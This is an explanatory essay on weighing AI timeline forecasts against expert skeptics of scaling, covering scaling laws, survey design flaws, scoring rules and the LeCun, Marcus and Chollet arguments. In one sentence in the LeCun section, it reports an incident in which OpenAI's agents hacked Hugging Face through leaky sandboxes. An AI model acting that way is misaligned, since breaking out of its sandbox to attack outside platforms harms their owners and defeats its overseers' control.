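# How AI timeline forecasts should weigh expert minorities who dispute scaling

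## What scaling is, and what a timeline forecast states

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated capability. Most of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Experts give dates for AGI that are decades apart, and much of the gap comes from disagreement about scaling, the practice of improving AI by using more computation and data. Some experts think the present approach (today's large neural networks, their training methods, and incremental improvements to both) will probably reach AGI if developers keep scaling it. Others think AGI needs an ingredient or design that these networks lack. People who have to plan around AI need a single set of probabilities before the experts settle the question, so they must decide how much weight to give the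 second group.

### Scaling laws

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. To train a language model, developers show it text and adjust the parameters so that the model gives more probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. The model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen.

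Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as the budget grows. For a developer who divides the budget well between model size and data, the curve is

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where L is the loss, C is the computation spent on training, and C_c is a constant that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their results. They measured computation in petaflop-days, each about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and on that scale C_c is about 310 million. A curve of this shape is a power law. One petaflop-day gives a loss of 2.66, ten give 2.37 and a hundred give 2.11. Every tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. In more familiar terms, a model with a loss of 2.66 is as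 unsure of the next token as someone guessing among 14 equally likely ones, and at 2.11 the number is about eight. Halving the loss takes roughly a million times the computation.

It's possible to look at this arithmetic and be impressed or unimpressed. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of computation, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the top end. But the gains get very expensive, and they also noted that the curve has to flatten eventually. Later versions of the formula build this in. The general form in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, adds a floor that no budget can get below:

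$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Some floor is only to be expected, since no model can know which of two equally good words a writer will pick.

Researchers don't agree on why the power laws hold. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a popular suggestion is that models inherit them from the data, because language is full of power laws, such as Zipf's law, which relates how common a word is to its rank. Without a settled explanation, we can't be sure the curve will continue past the measured range, though such extrapolations have a good record. The bigger problem for forecasting is that the formula predicts loss, and nobody has a formula for the loss at which a model can run a research project.

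### What counts as scaling now

In 2020 scaling meant pretraining bigger models on more text. Since 2024 developers have also put large amounts of computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, usually with answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also let models reason at the time of use, writing out long intermediate working before they answer, so a hard question can use far more computation than an easy one. Finally, they turn models into agents with software that lets them run code, read files and work through a task in many steps. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looks back at a forecast from March 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at the time of use and agent software would all keep producing progress through 2028, as all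 four have so far.

Newer kinds of scaling also follow regular patterns. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that loss follows a power law in computation when language models learn mathematics through reinforcement learning. Its experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters to predict how a 72-billion-parameter model would learn. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size for a given budget also follows a power law.

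*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports a different curve, in which the share of problems a model gets right rises in an S shape and levels off at a ceiling. The early part of a training run is enough to predict its final performance. The same experiments showed that a method that looks better on a small compute budget can turn out worse on a large one. Each ceiling applies to one training recipe on one set of problems, so it doesn't show where the whole approach will stop improving. But it does mean that "more computation always helps" is too simple, even for people who expect scaling to work.

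In 2021, doubting that predicting text would lead to AGI meant doubting the entire programme. That doubt now covers only one part of it, so a skeptic of the whole programme has to dispute the other parts too.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that newly added AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

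### How far AI has come

Because loss is a poor guide to ability, forecasters use direct measurements, and the one they cite most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, times them, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve of each agent's success rate against the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Unlike most paid work, they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's working day.

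How much the difference matters is in dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how agents perform in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to assume that agents can handle tasks as long in real work as they do on benchmarks. The evidence about the trend is weaker. Naam argues that real-world horizons are also growing more slowly than the forecasts implied, but for OpenAI this argument rests on data from only June to October.

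As of December 2026, AI is producing landmark research in fields where a computer can check the result, but it is much less reliable where the work requires judgment. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI had already solved another Millennium Prize problem this year, according to Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 and have doubled every three to four months since 2024. Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174 on Epoch's index of general capability, against a previous best of 169, and Bogaart and colleagues found that this beat even the faster trend that began with reasoning models in late 2024. AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment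 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led to an estimate that the company is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that abilities are getting harder to measure as they grow. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks that staff give them and that would take a person two to four hours. People at OpenAI still set the research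 priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

### Reading a timeline forecast

"AGI in 2034" is a poor forecast even if it turns out to be right, because it gives no hint of how surprised its author would be by 2029 or 2050. A proper timeline forecast gives, for each year, the probability that the stated capability will exist by then. Plotted, it is a curve that can only rise. Here is an invented one for AGI:

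| By the end of | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 | 2040 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that AGI exists | 10% | 25% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% |

The median is the year in which the curve reaches 50%, here 2034. The 10–90% range runs from 2028 to 2060, so this forecaster sees one chance in ten that AGI arrives by the end of 2028 and one in ten that it takes until after 2060. The range extends much further after the median than before it, as is common in such forecasts, because only so many years remain before 2034, while AGI could arrive any number of years after it. The 5% missing from the curve covers the possibilities that AGI arrives after 2100 or never arrives.

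The chance that AGI arrives between two dates is the probability that it arrives by the later date minus the probability that it arrives by the earlier one. Between the end of 2030 and the end of 2034, that is 50% minus 25%, or 25%. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the forecaster should drop the 25% assigned to earlier dates and rescale the rest, so the chance for those four years becomes 25 out of 75, or one in three. The median also moves from 2034 to about 2038, even if the forecaster has learned nothing else.

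Published forecasts often give only a point or two of the curve. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. They also expect an AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The 2050 median that Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, quotes from an expert panel only partly contradicts these forecasts. The panel forecast a different event, with its own threshold for cost, and its members answered in April and May, before METR published the assessment that moved Lifland and colleagues most. Two curves are comparable only if they describe the same event and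 the forecasters had roughly the same information.

### Calibration and the log score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is necessary but easy to achieve. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated without using any information about that day's weather.

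The log score also rewards knowledge. A forecaster's score on a question is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, so the best possible score is zero, for certainty in the right answer, and all other scores are negative. Williams recounts that superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) in a 2022 tournament put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. A system did so in July 2025, so their score is ln(0.023), or −3.77. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would have scored ln(0.5), or −0.69, whatever happened. If no system had succeeded, the superforecasters would have scored −0.02. Moving from 50% to 2.3% therefore meant risking a loss of 3.08 for a gain of 0.67, which makes sense only for a forecaster who is confident that no system will succeed.

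This is why the rule suits a dispute between confident experts. On average a forecaster does best by reporting exactly what they believe, and exaggeration costs more the further it goes. Anyone who gives an event zero probability and sees it happen scores minus infinity. (A language model's loss, incidentally, is the same quantity with the sign flipped, averaged over tokens.)

One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster, since events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 tries. Ten bad scores on AI questions aren't ten separate failures if a single wrong belief about the pace of progress produced them all. People most want to score forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but that question has no answer yet, so any track record has to come from nearer and narrower questions.

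### Two camps, one forecast

Scaling optimists are experts who think the present approach will probably reach AGI, and architectural skeptics are experts who think it lacks something essential. These views concern what AGI requires, not when it will arrive. An optimist might expect AGI in 2045 because chips and electricity will run short, and a skeptic might expect it in 2032 because someone will find what is missing. Many people who doubt the most dramatic forecasts belong to neither group. Those whom Williams calls responsible sceptics mostly accept where AI is heading but question how fast and how far it will go.

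Suppose that 80 of 100 experts are optimists who give AGI by 2035 a probability of 60%, and the other 20 are skeptics who give it 10% (these numbers are again invented). The average of all 100 forecasts is 50%, whether the optimists reached their view independently or all got it from the same three charts, and whether the skeptics have spent their careers on the disputed ability or none of them has used a new model since 2023. Adopting the majority's 60% instead would discard whatever the skeptics know, while adopting the skeptics' 10% would ignore a long run of measured progress. The skeptics may deserve much more or much less than the 20% weight they get in the average, but a forecaster can't tell which from the number of experts on each side.

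## Establishing who is in the minority, and on which question

Architectural skeptics appear to be a minority at the leading AI laboratories, whose heads publicly predict human-level AI within a few years. But they seem to be a majority in the most quoted survey on scaling, in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, polled its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025).

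Both impressions may be right, because they concern different people. Researchers have also asked AI experts different survey questions at different times. Before giving "the minority" a weight, a forecaster has to write down who is in it and what they believe.

### What the surveys asked

Three other projects usually come up alongside the AAAI survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey of more than 4,000 researchers who have published AI papers. AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 when machines would outperform humans at every task. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts new forecasting questions to the same AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers about once a month, with superforecasters as a comparison group. Its eighth round covered AGI, and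 the results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Evidence of the laboratories' views comes mainly from their leaders' public statements, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, summarise as predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029.

| Source | Who answered | When | Question | Answer |
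|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 475 people, 67% academic, 19% corporate | By March 2025 | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76%: unlikely or very unlikely |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 paper authors, 77% in universities or research organisations | June–July 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3%: existential risk |
| AI Impacts | 2,778 researchers who publish in major conferences and journals | 2023 | When will machines outperform humans at every task? | 50% chance by 2047 |
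| Forecasting Research Institute | The expert panel and superforecasters | April–May 2026 | If most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, when will that be? | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Of these questions, only AAAI's is about scaling, and its result is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. A little over 55% chose reasoning, 31% chose embodied AI (such as robots), and 36% chose *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter that includes a warning that these respondents selected themselves. If the share who chose AGI was in the same range, the result means 76% of roughly 150 to 260 people. About a fifth of the whole sample were students. AAAI also did this work between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems was new, so the phrase "current AI approaches"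 covered less than it does today.

News reports then changed the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents the 76% as a verdict on large language models, and as the view of all 475 people. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes a vote on whether neural networks alone would be enough, in which most people wanted a large amount of symbolic AI, an older kind that works with explicit rules and logic. AAAI asked about symbolic AI under the reasoning theme, where 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. The article seems to have combined two questions about different goals, which different people may have answered.

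The UCL survey is much larger, but it hardly bears on timelines. O'Donovan and colleagues infer from the 3%, and from the many people who named misuse, misinformation or jobs instead, that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology". But someone who expects AGI in 2032 can easily worry more about criminals using it than about extinction. The survey also asked whether AGI is inevitable, but someone can believe it is and still expect it to take a century. The paper came out in March 2026, but the answers predate the first reasoning models.

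AI Impacts asked for dates, and the answers were unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median fell from 2060 to 2047 between two similar surveys a year apart. The wording of the question made an even larger difference. The median was 2116 when AI Impacts asked about the full automation of every occupation instead of machines outperforming humans at every task.

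The panel's median date of 2050 applies only if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If that happens, the chances are 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, and a median around 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers, but it's more useful to a forecaster than 2050.

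Laboratory leaders expect AGI much sooner than any of these groups do, but their staff may not agree with them. Murphy and colleagues found that the panel's industry members gave forecasts much like those of its computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. The differences were small and rarely statistically significant. However, this is weak evidence about the laboratories because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. None of this evidence shows what share of laboratory researchers are architectural skeptics.

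### Four claims that people merge

Someone who "doubts scaling" may believe any of these:

- The present approach has a ceiling, so more computation and data won't take it all the way to AGI.
- An ingredient is missing, and AGI needs something that today's networks lack by design.
- Progress will be slow, with AGI still decades away.
- Economic effects will be slow, even if AI becomes very capable.

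Someone is an architectural skeptic only if they think current designs lack something AGI requires. The AAAI question was about whether scaling would reach AGI, so a respondent who expected developers to run out of text, chips, electricity or money first could have answered "unlikely" without thinking anything was wrong with the design. The 76% figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of architectural skeptics among those who answered.

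A missing ingredient doesn't imply a late date either. Take an imaginary researcher who is 80% sure that one is missing. She thinks that in each year from 2027 there is a 10% chance that someone finds it, and that developers would then need two years to build it into a working system. For AGI to exist by the end of 2034, someone has to find the ingredient by the end of 2032, and six years at 10% a year give a 47% chance of that. If nothing is missing after all, she gives AGI a 70% chance by the same date. Her overall probability is

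$$0.8 \times 0.47 + 0.2 \times 0.70 \approx 0.52$$

which makes her median 2034, well before that of an optimist who expects shortages of chips and power to delay AGI until the 2040s.

Some experts question whether scaling is enough to reach AGI but still think AGI could arrive soon. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, but he has still given it about even odds of arriving by 2030. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal note that even some of the most publicly skeptical researchers don't rule out AGI this decade.

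Forecasts about the economy are a poor guide to what someone thinks of AI's abilities. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts and superforecasters about the two separately. The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet the median economist forecast growth of only 2.5% a year. When asked to assume the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical work, the median economist still expected growth of just 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mostly from different beliefs about what capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

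### How wording misleads

In the panel's first round, in 2025, members read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. They were asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The first version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues misreported these estimates as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

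The share of the panel that a panelist expects to choose "rapid" can be very different from his own probability of rapid progress, and the difference is easy to miss. Suppose he gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 15% would choose it if it didn't. He should expect a share of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 30%, which is 1.5 times his own probability. Another panelist might also answer 30% because she is certain that progress will be moderate and that 30% of her colleagues will call it rapid.

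After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert predicts 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute asked about panelists' votes because it wants to score the forecasts, and votes are easy to count, whereas no official body will announce in 2030 which scenario came true. Correcting the text doesn't fix the answers, though. At least one panelist has said that he gave his own probability by mistake, and he is unlikely to be the only one.

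The labels are also misleading. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. The panel had no slower option, so this one also had to cover a complete standstill. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a plateau at close to current levels, which could lead readers to mistake the 28% for support for the view that AI is about to stall.

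The panel's AGI question also depends on votes, since it resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045. The institute's summary gives two different definitions of AGI, which could be met years apart. In the main text, AGI has to beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead requires it to outperform the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

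### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Most experts who receive these surveys don't take part. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the number invited. For the expert panel, 11% of the people on the list of policy researchers took part (96 of 881), compared with 3.5% of those on the industry list (57 of 1,640).

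The people who joined the panel differed from those who didn't. Employees of top AI laboratories were 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, were 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents, under a broad definition that included anyone working on AI safety. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the responses to match the original list, and the results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the adjustment works only if laboratory employees who spend 44 minutes on a survey have similar views to those who ignore the invitation. It's hard to guess which way the error would go, because researchers who think AGI is two years off may feel too busy to answer, and so may those who find the subject silly.

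Of the 339 experts in the panel's first three rounds, 187 were economists or policy researchers. They know about growth and regulation, but few of them will have special insight into whether neural networks lack something essential. Dropping them would probably not change the dates much, since the groups gave such similar forecasts. The wide disagreements were between individual experts. For example, a quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%.

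Experts can build a track record on nearer-term questions, such as progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that this progress was faster than most of the panel expected. Experts can even be wrong about which side is the minority. In a 2022 survey, language researchers greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scaling.

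Both camps also have something to gain. Many laboratory employees own shares in their companies, whose value depends partly on investors' faith in scaling, and their leaders have to justify enormous spending on computation. Some skeptics have companies of their own. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, left Meta to found a company that pursues a different design and has better prospects if he is right. Academics have research programs, students and grants to protect. Of respondents to the questions in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, 74% agreed that hype was driving the direction of AI research, and researchers whose own approach has fallen out of favor have a reason to agree. AAAI also describes a habit of caution that the field learned from the "AI winters" after earlier over-promising.

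O'Donovan and colleagues advise skepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in the technology they are assessing. Applied evenly, this would leave few people worth listening to. A stake is a good reason to discount someone's confidence, but it's weak evidence that they are wrong, partly because people often hold the belief before they acquire the stake. People who believe in scaling take jobs at the laboratories, and people who don't may start something else, so opinions and interests would be correlated even if money had never changed anyone's mind. Rewards for accuracy would help, and the panel offers them, but they can influence a forecast for 2050 only if the forecaster cares about being paid in 2050.

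### Writing down the proposition and the population

Before giving a group of experts any weight, a forecaster can make a short record of what the group believes:

1. Write the claim as one sentence, with the capability, the method and the date if the claim has them. If it mixes a ceiling, a missing ingredient, slow progress and slow economic effects, split it.
2. Copy the question, the definitions and the answer options from the original survey. A news report won't do.
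3. Note who received an invitation, who answered this particular question, and in which month.
4. Note what kind of number the result is: a share of people, a probability, a date that assumes the event will happen, or a guess at how others will vote.
5. List who is missing, and what those who answered stand to gain.

In the AAAI survey, as of March 2025, 76% of a mostly academic group who had chosen to answer questions about AGI thought that scaling the approaches of the time was unlikely to produce it. This figure is the share who believe scaling has a ceiling. It gives no date and doesn't show how many of them think an ingredient is missing. Few respondents worked in companies, and many had research programs that compete with scaling for money and students.

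The panel had few laboratory staff when it began. The record for its eighth round would be that in April and May 2026 the typical expert saw about a 40% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2050 that AGI exists. The question was about when AGI will arrive, by any method, so neither side of the scaling dispute can count the answer as support for its view.

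## Turning the skeptics' arguments into claims that can be tested

The claim that AGI needs something today's networks lack is too vague to test, because it has no date and the two camps haven't agreed on what would refute it. The arguments behind it are more useful because each rests on a mechanism. If that mechanism works as skeptics describe, AI should keep failing at certain tasks however much computation developers add. AI has already stopped failing at some of them, and it's too early to tell for the others.

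### Errors that pile up

Yann LeCun's best-known argument concerns the way language models write, one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. Suppose that every step has a probability e of going wrong, that the errors are independent, and that the model can never undo one. The chance that an answer of n steps is still correct at the end is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

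With an error rate of 1% per step, a 100-step answer is right 37% of the time and a 1,000-step answer about 0.004% of the time. More computation can reduce the error rate, but accuracy still falls exponentially with length, so long pieces of reasoning should remain out of reach.

One reply is that, by the chain rule of probability, any distribution over whole answers equals a product of next-token probabilities, so a perfect next-token predictor is possible in principle for any task. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that this only shows what such a system could express. A real model will still make some mistakes.

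A better reply is that models can notice mistakes and go back. If a model repairs 99% of its errors, the effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.01%, and the 1,000-step answer comes out right 90% of the time. If it repairs only 90% of them, the figure is 37%. So the argument depends on how well models detect their own errors, which the formula leaves out. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes self-correction in the middle of an answer as routine, and also disputes the assumption that every token is equally risky. Its formula separates the k key tokens that hold an answer together from the rest:

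$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If 20 of an answer's 1,000 tokens are key, and the error rate is 1% on those and 0.001% on the others, the chance of a correct answer is 81%. But that chance still declines exponentially with length if the number of key tokens grows in proportion.

Optimists can also use LeCun's formula. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69/e, so cutting the per-step error rate e from 1% to 0.1% raises that length from 69 steps to 693. On a benchmark of single-step tasks, the same improvement would raise the score by less than one percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to explain how progress can look slow on short tests while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially. Its experiments also showed that models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes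 are in their context, an effect that LeCun's formula does not include. Larger models had the same weakness, but letting models reason before answering reduced it.

The strong version of the argument has failed. Time horizons have grown from seconds to many hours, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a long chain in which one uncorrected error is fatal. A weaker version survives. *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy still falls rapidly on long puzzles even when each step is easy, and that scaling improves the individual steps but doesn't fix the problem. Breaking the task into parts and checking a few steps ahead helped. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* raises a further concern about training, where the model always sees the correct earlier tokens and can learn to rely on them instead of learning to plan. Models failed a toy path-finding problem for this reason, and training them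 to predict several tokens at once helped.

None of these remedies requires a new kind of network, so the weaker version is poor evidence for a missing ingredient. It would be stronger evidence if someone took tasks that no program can check, made them ten times as long without making any step harder, and found that two new generations of models did no better than the old generation.

### Models of the physical world

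LeCun now relies more on a different argument, which is also the reason for his company, AMI Labs. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he said that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, but that most of the real world is much harder to predict. His evidence, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, was that no robot can do a task without training for it and no car can drive itself everywhere, though any teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying on the same day that outside mathematics and software, AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated.

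The exception for mathematics and software is a large concession, because his earlier argument implies that accumulated errors should do the most damage in long proofs and programs. He hasn't softened his conclusion, though. In an April lecture, according to Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he still thought language models were a dead end.

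A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, including what an action would cause, so a system can test plans before acting. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, turns each scene into a compact summary and predicts the summary of what comes next. Predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details nobody could foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the main results for V-JEPA 2, a model of this type from his time at Meta. After general training on internet video and less than 62 hours of robot footage, it could plan simple movements, and it could pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the robot footage.

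That is an impressive result for so little robot data, but the general training used more than a million hours of video, so it isn't much like a teenager learning to drive. Picking up objects is also much easier than housework. AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to take this work further. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), papers from LeCun's circle in late May gave JEPA some theoretical support but also showed that current models are brittle.

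Optimists can reply that AGI, defined by cognitive work, may not need any of this. A system could run a legal department without being able to load a dishwasher. LeCun's argument affects an AGI forecast only as far as office work depends on the same understanding of cause and effect, and progress in research suggests a lot of it doesn't. Optimists can also reply that language models are learning about the physical world anyway, since developers now train the leading ones on images as well as text.

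Household robots would test the second reply, provided the forecaster records what kind of model controls each one. If a robot controlled by a network developed from a language model can tidy kitchens it has never seen, LeCun is wrong about what such models can learn. If a robot built on JEPA can do this years earlier, he is largely right. If both fail, that would support his argument only a little, because the cause could be their motors, hands or batteries.

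His October interview with Fortune belongs in a separate record. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him blaming "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes for the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Someone could agree with this and still expect language models to reach AGI in 2029.

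### Generalizing beyond the training data

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn patterns that hold for their training examples but fail outside them. In his classic illustration, a small network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones. Their last digit is always 0, so the network gets odd numbers wrong, while a person sees at once that the rule is "repeat the input". Marcus proposes adding symbolic AI, which uses variables and rules that apply to any value.

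Defenders of scaling usually reply that a large enough training set covers nearly all useful tasks, and that big networks learn general procedures as well as examples. This is hard to check because the leading developers don't publish their training data, so a fair test needs tasks that no developer could have trained a model on.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of video-game-like puzzles with no instructions, comes close. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on it in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote out the mechanics of each unfamiliar game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game's state. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and its use of symbolic world models "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He said the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected the best performance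 in domains where a computer can verify the answer.

Marcus has a case that symbols are useful, but the dispute is over whether AGI needs a design that the present approach lacks. On that question, Astra looks like evidence for the optimists. If a large network learned to write its own symbols during ordinary training, nobody had to build them in. As Marcus says, outsiders know little about how the system works, so OpenAI may have added a symbolic component by hand. That would support his view, and the company could settle the question by publishing the design.

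Robustness is easier to test from outside. Testers can change details that shouldn't matter to a task (names, colors, the order of the facts) and measure how far the score falls. If the drop is as large in 2028's models as in today's, Marcus is right about something important. Weak evidence supports his view that symbols add something. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combining it with a neural system worked better than either alone. The best neural models solve more than 90% of the puzzles on the official leaderboard, but at far greater cost.

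### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines skill as how well a system does a task and intelligence as how efficiently it picks up new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. A system can become skilled by training on enormous amounts of data and still be slow to learn anything new. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet argued that language models struggled with ARC because every puzzle is new and they couldn't rely on memorized solutions.

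In ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts an agent in a small game, where it has to discover the controls and the goal. People can solve all the games. The scores below come from the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, except for the last column, which is from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

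| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other setup, software from the model's developer also preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies. The higher score matters more to a forecaster who wants to know what AI can do, because customers can use the same software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made this point in July about an older model.

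These results count against the claim that scaling has stopped producing general ability. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, said that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". This may still be literally true, because most of the gains since then could have come from reinforcement learning and reasoning at the time of use, but those are also part of the present approach. ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for about five years after its release in 2019. The leading models mastered ARC-AGI-2 in little more than a year and ARC-AGI-3 in six months.

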